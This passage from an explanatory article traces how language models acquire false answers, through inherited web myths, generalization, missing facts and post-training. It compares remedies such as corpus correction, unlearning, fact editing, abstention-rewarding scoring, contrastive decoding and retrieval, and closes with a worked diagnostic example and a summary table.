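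The two explanations mostly address different questions. The results of Kang and colleagues describe what a model outputs when it hasn't learned the answer, and interference explains how it loses the ability to give an answer it had learned. Both explanations may be incomplete. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on seven kinds of fact absent from the fine-tuning data, though less than on the kinds that were included. They attribute this to the model learning to answer without knowledge, since learning where one thing is located has little to do with who founded another. Under either explanation, the errors result from training on true data and are errors of generalization.

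### From one model to the next through the web

A model's errors can also reach training data through the web, but this route is slower and researchers know less about it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 collection contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most central websites, those that other well-connected sites link to, and 27.5% on the least central. They corrected for errors in the AI-detection software but did not check whether the text was true.

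*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI text makes the web less accurate and found no statistically significant evidence that it does. This is weak reassurance because, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the fact-check covered only about 250 websites and only claims that annotators could clearly refute. A made-up birthday for an obscure person could easily escape such a check, because annotators may have nothing to compare it with.

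Small editions of Wikipedia offer a clearer example of machine-made errors in likely training text. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language editions said that 40–60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. An article in the Greenlandic edition reportedly listed Canada's population as 41. For a language with little other text online, such pages could make up much of what a model learns from. But these reports establish only that the errors are on Wikipedia, not whether later models repeat them.

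In December 2023, the chatbot Grok declined a request by citing "OpenAI's use case policy", although xAI, a rival company, had developed Grok. We don't know for certain how Grok learned to say this. Igor Babushkin, an xAI researcher, said that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally included some in Grok's training data, The Hindu reported. The statement would have been true of ChatGPT and, like GPT-3's claim to be human, became false only when the model repeated it.

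Grok may also have learned the phrase more directly, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* reports that when a court asked Musk in 2026 whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he replied that this was a general practice. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the phrase came from the web or from distillation.

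Language models inherited the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" rather than inventing it, so the phrase followed the route in a different order. Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers containing it by April 2025 and found that it had become more common in the 2020s. If some of those papers' authors used a language model to write, the model put an inherited falsehood back into the text that future models will learn from. None of these cases is documented along the whole route, from one model's invention to a web page and then to another model's answer.

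Many researchers who study this loop are interested in *model collapse*, which is a different problem. *Losing our Tail, Again* defines it as the gradual distortion of the data when models repeatedly train on machine-made text, which makes rare words and forms even rarer. A false birthday can pass from one model to the next even when this distortion doesn't occur.

### Which training stage, and when

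We therefore have to name a training stage and a date to say where a falsehood came from. Searching only the pretraining corpus can give the wrong answer. The search would find no page that places Mount Everest in Arizona, so we might attribute the claim to generalization alone and miss the reinforcement learning that made it more likely. Searching the post-training documents too would help only if the developer had saved the rollouts, which the model writes during training. If the error came from fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, a search of the fine-tuning data would find only true statements.

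Developers who keep checkpoints can ask the base model, the fine-tuned model and the final assistant the same question. If the base model already gives the false answer about as often as the assistant does, the cause is probably in pretraining. If the answer becomes common only during reinforcement learning, developers can look for the cause in the rollouts.

Dates can help trace a falsehood that may have reached a model through the web. A model cannot have learned a claim from a page that appeared after its training data ended. Since AI text was rare before 2022, a false statement in an older crawl most likely came from a person, or from older software such as a scanner. If the earliest page containing the statement dates from 2025, a language model may have written it. Finding that page could explain why a newer model repeats a false birthday for Kalai, but not why the older model generated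 it.

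## Choosing a remedy by the origin of the error

A developer can address a false answer by changing the corpus before training, by changing the model's parameters after training, or by changing what the model reads or how the software picks words while the model answers. The goldfish myth and the invented birthday need different treatment at each stage.

### Filtering and correcting documents

The most direct remedy for an inherited falsehood is to remove it from the training data. This can work completely in fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues planted false facts, only the models trained on the planted examples repeated them, so removing all of those examples would have prevented the error. Ladhak and colleagues' filter was imperfect but still prevented most of the invented names in their news summaries.

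Pretraining corpora are harder to clean because a myth appears in many wordings. In the idealized model trained on 700 pages with a myth and 300 with the fact, deleting half of the false pages lowers the probability of the myth only from 0.70 to 0.54. Correcting those 350 pages instead lowers it to 0.35, because the corpus then has 350 false pages and 650 true ones. The model can also still learn everything else on the corrected pages. But somebody has to know the right answer, and a language model that does the rewriting may add errors of its own. Either change helps only models that the developer has yet to train.

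### Rebuttals and preference training

Developers can also leave the myth in the training data and add text that refutes it. In the idealized model, lowering the myth's probability from 0.70 to 0.05 would take 13,000 more true pages. Real models also use context, so developers may need far fewer pages if those pages name the myth and reject it.

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose fine-tuning models on false claims paired with corrections. These pairs make up 5–10% of the training tokens. They think models reproduce misinformation mostly by learning persuasive patterns, such as false presuppositions and made-up citations, and that the pairs teach models to resist these patterns. In four families of open models, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 12 percentage points and the rate of rejecting misinformation by 30. The evidence is encouraging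 but thin, because it comes from a position paper and a model can do well on TruthfulQA by picking up surface features of the correct answers. A better test would use obscure myths that appear in none of the training pairs.

Ordinary post-training works in a similar way when raters mark a true answer as better than a myth, and it reduces common misconceptions. It suits myths that the raters recognize, because a rater who believes a myth will reward it. Obscure false claims may never come up. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen false statements in a model's reasoning, so a developer who uses it against myths should check the reasoning as well as the final answers.

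### Unlearning false documents

*Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain documents, using much less computation than retraining. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers use the term for two different goals. They use *untraining* for removing the influence of particular documents, and reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behavior, of which those documents are only examples.

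Perfect untraining would give the same result as counterfactual retraining, so it would remove only what the documents contributed. For an odd claim that a model would never have produced without them, that is nearly everything. In the invented fortune cookie example, however, the probability of the answer "China" would fall only from 0.60 to 0.50. Unlearning the whole concept of where fortune cookies come from would remove the rest, but then the model couldn't give the right answer either.

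In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning false training data restores a model's correct answers. They took 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages that misstated them, for example by saying that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They trained models on these passages, applied an unlearning method, and asked about the original facts.

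One common method, *gradient ascent*, reverses training to raise the loss on the false passages. It removed the false answers but often failed to restore the true ones. This makes sense, because lowering the probability of "United States" does not determine which answer should replace it. Preference-based methods, such as *negative preference optimization* (NPO), restored the true answers in most cases. Recovery was harder when the false facts were mixed with unrelated text, as they often are on the web, or when the model had already been unsure of the true fact.

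In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with other models and found that the existing methods worked less well. The table shows the share of questions the models answered correctly.

| Stage or method | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the false passages | 64.80% | 49.76% |
| After training on them | 44.31% | 37.60% |
| GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent | 26.08% | 21.28% |
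| NPO | 48.45% | 34.73% |
| SatImp, the best existing method | 49.19% | 40.25% |
| Model State Arithmetic, best version | 63.95% | 47.80% |

The last row is their own method, which uses a checkpoint from before the model read the false passages. They fine-tune this checkpoint on the passages, measure how its parameters change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the final model:

θ_new = θ_final − α · (θ₁ − θ₀)

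Here θ₀ is the checkpoint's parameters, θ₁ is its parameters after fine-tuning on the false passages, and α is the size of the correction. The correction recovered about 96% of Llama's lost accuracy, compared with 24% for SatImp. Even a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier brought OLMo back to 45.67%.

The test favors unlearning in some ways. The models had already learned the true facts, they were trained on the false passages last, and the researchers knew exactly which passages to remove. A popular myth occurs throughout the pretraining corpus, so there may be no useful checkpoint from before the model was trained on it. These methods therefore suit a bad batch of recent data better than an old misconception.

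### Deleted claims that follow from what remains

A model may also work out a deleted claim from facts it still has. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of deleting the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model still has the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone who extracts them can deduce the deleted one. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) defines a score for how strongly the remaining facts support the deleted one.

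Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 700 facts about 100 fictional people, then tried to delete one family relationship at a time, along with enough of the facts that implied it to prevent it from being deduced. Gradient ascent could remove the single fact with little damage. But none of the four methods they tested could both remove at least 80% of the necessary facts and keep at least 80% of the others. The best combination kept 77% of the others, which is still a large loss when the aim is to delete one fact.

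Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, found a similar trade-off in larger models, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can also be inferred from their having the same parents. They deleted 100 such facts either alone, with all the supporting facts they could find, or with a small selection of supporting facts that broke every chain of inference they had found, favoring those the model was least sure of. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google.

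| Facts deleted | Weakening of the chains (0 to 1) | Nearby answers unchanged | Score on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| Targets only | 0.552 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and a small selection | 0.690 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

Deleting all the supporting facts ruined the model. The damage was much smaller in Qwen3.5-27B, where 70.7% of nearby answers stayed the same. The second column measures whether the model still has the supporting facts, not how often it uses them to reach the deleted conclusion. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a deleted claim can return than of how often it does.

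All the facts in these two studies were true within their fictional worlds, but a model can also infer falsehoods from other claims it has learned. If it infers from false distances that City 50337 is Lagos, deleting only that conclusion leaves the distances in place, so the developer should delete them too. If the supporting claims are true, deleting them would damage the model just to suppress one bad inference.

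### Editing a single fact

Editing methods change a model's parameters so that it gives a specified new answer. Some are based on the hypothesis that certain layers store facts, and they calculate the change to those layers directly. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues point out in *RESTOR* that editing requires the correct fact, whereas unlearning requires only the documents that contain the falsehood.

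Editing suits a known falsehood with a known correction, such as the claim that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F. A developer could also look up Kalai's birthday and insert it, but the model would still invent dates for everyone else. After an edit, the developer should test whether the model still uses the falsehood in other tasks. Models that had learned the false temperature used it in code for a smart oven, and an edited model might answer correctly about cakes but still write the wrong temperature into the code.

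### Rare facts and their frequent rivals

For errors of generalization, a developer can add more statements of the true fact to the training data. Varied wording probably helps. Slocum and colleagues found that models applied an implanted claim more widely when the documents stating it were more diverse. The implanted claims were false, but true ones should work the same way. But rewording can't supply a fact that nobody has written down, such as a person's birthday. Timing also matters, because fine-tuning a finished model on unfamiliar facts can make it less accurate on facts it learned earlier.

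When a frequent fact overshadows a rare one, the developer can rebalance them. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, each halving of the popularity ratio should lower the relative error rate by the same amount. Moving from 100:1 to 50:1 takes twice as many statements of the rare fact, while moving from 100:1 to 12.5:1 takes eight times as many and lowers the error rate by only three times as much. Nobody can rebalance every pair of similar facts on the web, and adding text about one fact may also make it overshadow another.

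### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

If the model lacks a fact and the developer can't supply it, the model should abstain. Most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that response below an answer with invented details.

They propose stating a *confidence target*, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

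p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which does not match their formula and would make guessing worthwhile above a probability of about 0.67.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score at t = 0.75 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1/365 (a random birthday) | −2.99 | "I don't know" |
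| 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 · 3 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 · 3 = 0 | Either |
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 · 3 = +0.60 | Answer |

A confidence target of 0.5 makes the penalty for a wrong answer 1 point, and a target of 0.9 makes it 9. Unless a model is always right, it cannot be the best at every hidden penalty, but it can adapt to each one if the instructions state the target. Developers can check whether it adapts by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different targets. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

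Such scoring can change behavior. Kang and colleagues gave their models 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, which led the models to decline unfamiliar questions. This rule amounts to a confidence target of 0.6. They used multiple-choice questions, and free writing may be harder. Abstention also withholds correct answers. At a target of 0.75, a model that is right 60% of the time on some kind of question would decline every question of that kind, including those it would have answered correctly.

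### Reasoning step by step

Reasoning helps most when the model has the information but fails to use it. Reasoning let DeepSeek-R1 count the letters that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted, and in experiments by Calderon and colleagues it recovered far more of the facts that models had stored than of the facts they had not stored. It is a poor remedy for a firmly learned falsehood, since longer reasoning barely changed the answers of models with implanted false claims.

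Step-by-step reasoning is not reliable against overshadowing either. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on one of their overshadowing tests by 1.0 and 2.5 percentage points for the two models they tried. Taking the most consistent of several answers also lowered accuracy, perhaps because repetition favors the popular answer.

### Contrastive decoding

Zhang and colleagues therefore changed how the software chooses words. Their method, *CoDA*, removes parts of the prompt in turn to find a word that the model is neglecting. In one of their examples, Qwen named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning. The software compares the probability of each candidate next word y with and without the neglected word:

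score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the neglected word)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Bengio" has a probability of 0.40 with "African" in the prompt and 0.50 without it, while the name of an African researcher has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01. Bengio's score is ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.22 and the other name's is ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61, so the software chooses the second name. To avoid choosing nonsense, it considers only words with at least 1% of the top word's probability.

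The reported gains of 13.1, 18.3 and 27.9 percentage points are the best result on each of three tests.

| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap (proverbs) | Llama-2-7B | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap | Llama-2-7B | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| Overshadowing | Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 49.5% |

The smallest gain on any part of these tests was 5.5 points. CoDA requires no new training, but the models still gave wrong answers more than half the time in all three rows. The models are also old, and MemoTrap and NQ-Swap test whether a model follows a prompt that conflicts with what it has learned, which is only part of the problem. CoDA worked less well when the frequent fact was more dominant. It would be a bad choice for the goldfish myth, because "three seconds" is probably much more likely with "goldfish" in the prompt than without it, so the subtraction could favor the myth.

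### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Cleaning the corpus does not stop a model from inventing birthdays. It can even make the problem slightly worse, because if a birthday appears on two pages and the filter discards one, that birthday becomes a singleton.

Abstention training fails differently on a misconception the model holds confidently. Suppose the model gives the goldfish myth a probability of 0.95. At a target of 0.75, its expected score by its own probabilities is 0.95 − 0.05 · 3 = 0.80, so it answers with the myth and loses 3 points. If the question appears in training, the penalty may remove this myth, but a similar myth outside the training set would remain. A contested myth with a probability of 0.70 falls below the target, so the model would abstain. That is better than repeating the myth, but the user still doesn't get the correct fact, which the model may have learned.

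The third mistake is to delete documents because an attribution method ranked them as proponents. In Li and colleagues' tests with harmful examples, 77–90% of the 250 documents that a standard influence function ranked highest were harmless. Even an accurate ranking can include true pages, since a true page can raise the probability of a false answer. Removing influential pages can also damage other answers, as happened when Yu and colleagues retrained their model. A developer should therefore read the proponents and delete only those that make a false claim.

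### Whether retrieval makes the origin irrelevant

A critic could reply that most of this diagnosis is unnecessary. *Retrieval* gives the model relevant documents to read before it answers, and a fact-checker can compare each claim in the answer with a trusted source. A reliable page with the correct fact corrects a myth and a guess equally well. Outsiders usually can't establish an error's origin, and even developers with full access get uncertain results from attribution. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. Hu and colleagues' scientist questions also support the critic, since most of the errors came from facts that the models could use once they were in the prompt.

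This argument is right about well-documented facts that the model recalls badly, but it is weaker for the other two cases. If a model inherited a myth from the web, a web search may well return the same myth. A search for "vegetative electron microscopy", for example, can find published papers that use the phrase. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can override a model's preference for credible sources, so that preference is only a partial safeguard. A fact-checker that relies on the same pages will accept the same falsehood.

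If a model guessed because a fact is missing from its training data, it may be missing from the web too. A search for an obscure person's birthday can return nothing, and the model must again choose between guessing and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards the guess. Retrieval also doesn't help when a model miscounts the letters in a word.

Someone with a trustworthy source can correct a single answer without knowing where the error came from. A developer who wants a retrieval system to work on thousands of questions needs to know the origin of the errors, because the system needs better sources to correct inherited myths and a rule for abstaining when the search finds nothing, so that the model doesn't generate a falsehood by generalizing.

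### From a wrong answer to a remedy

Suppose a developer with full access to an open model sees it answer that fortune cookies originated in China. The results below are invented.

The developer first turns off web search and asks again. If the error disappeared, a retrieved page would be the cause and the remedy would be better sources. The error remains, so the developer asks ten times with different wording. The model names China six times, the United States three times and Japan once. Ten different countries would have suggested that the model was guessing and that abstention training might help. This mixture is ambiguous, because a contested claim can also produce it.

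Next, the developer lets the model reason before it answers, but the output is still "China" about as often. A correct answer would have shown that the model can reach the fact, and turning on reasoning for such questions might have been enough. The base model also produces "China", which points to pretraining. If the error had appeared only during reinforcement learning, the developer would look at the saved rollouts and the reward instead.

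A corpus search finds 400 pages that make the claim, 200 that give the real history and 9,000 that mention fortune cookies together with Chinese restaurants. If no page had made the claim, there would have been nothing to filter. To test whether deleting the 400 pages would fix the error, the developer trains two smaller models, one on the full corpus and one without those pages. Removing the pages lowers the probability of "China" only from 0.60 to 0.50. A fall to 0.05 would have justified relying on the filter.

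Most of the error therefore comes from the association with Chinese restaurants. The 9,000 pages behind that association are true and should stay in the training data. The developer corrects the 400 false pages, adds varied accounts of the real history, and trains the small model again. The developer also asks about foods that do come from China, to check that the retrained model doesn't deny their origin. If "China" becomes a rare answer, the same changes can go into the next full training run. Until then, editing the current model or giving it a reliable retrieved page can correct its answer.

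Without access to the corpus, the developer could still run the first tests but could not tell whether the error came from the false pages or from the association. Retrieval from a chosen source would then be the sensible remedy.

| Origin | Telltale evidence | Suitable remedy | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that state the falsehood | The answer becomes rare when training leaves those pages out | Filter or correct the pages, add rebuttals, edit the fact | The filter misses paraphrases, or a search returns the same myth |
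| False premises | No page states the conclusion, but it follows from false pages | Correct or remove the premises | The developer deletes only the conclusion, and the model infers it again |
| A missing fact | Answers vary, and the corpus contains neither the fact nor the false answer | Reward abstention, or supply the fact | The developer cleans the data, or a search finds nothing and the model guesses |
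| A known fact that the model fails to use | The model answers correctly after reasoning or in another wording | Reasoning, retrieval, more varied statements of the fact | The more familiar answer still wins |
| A frequent association between true facts | The error persists without the false pages, and its proponents are true | Rebalancing, contrastive decoding, retrieval | The developer deletes the true proponents and damages other answers |
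| Post-training | The error is rare in the base model and common in the assistant | Change the reward or the fine-tuning data | The developer searches only the pretraining corpus |
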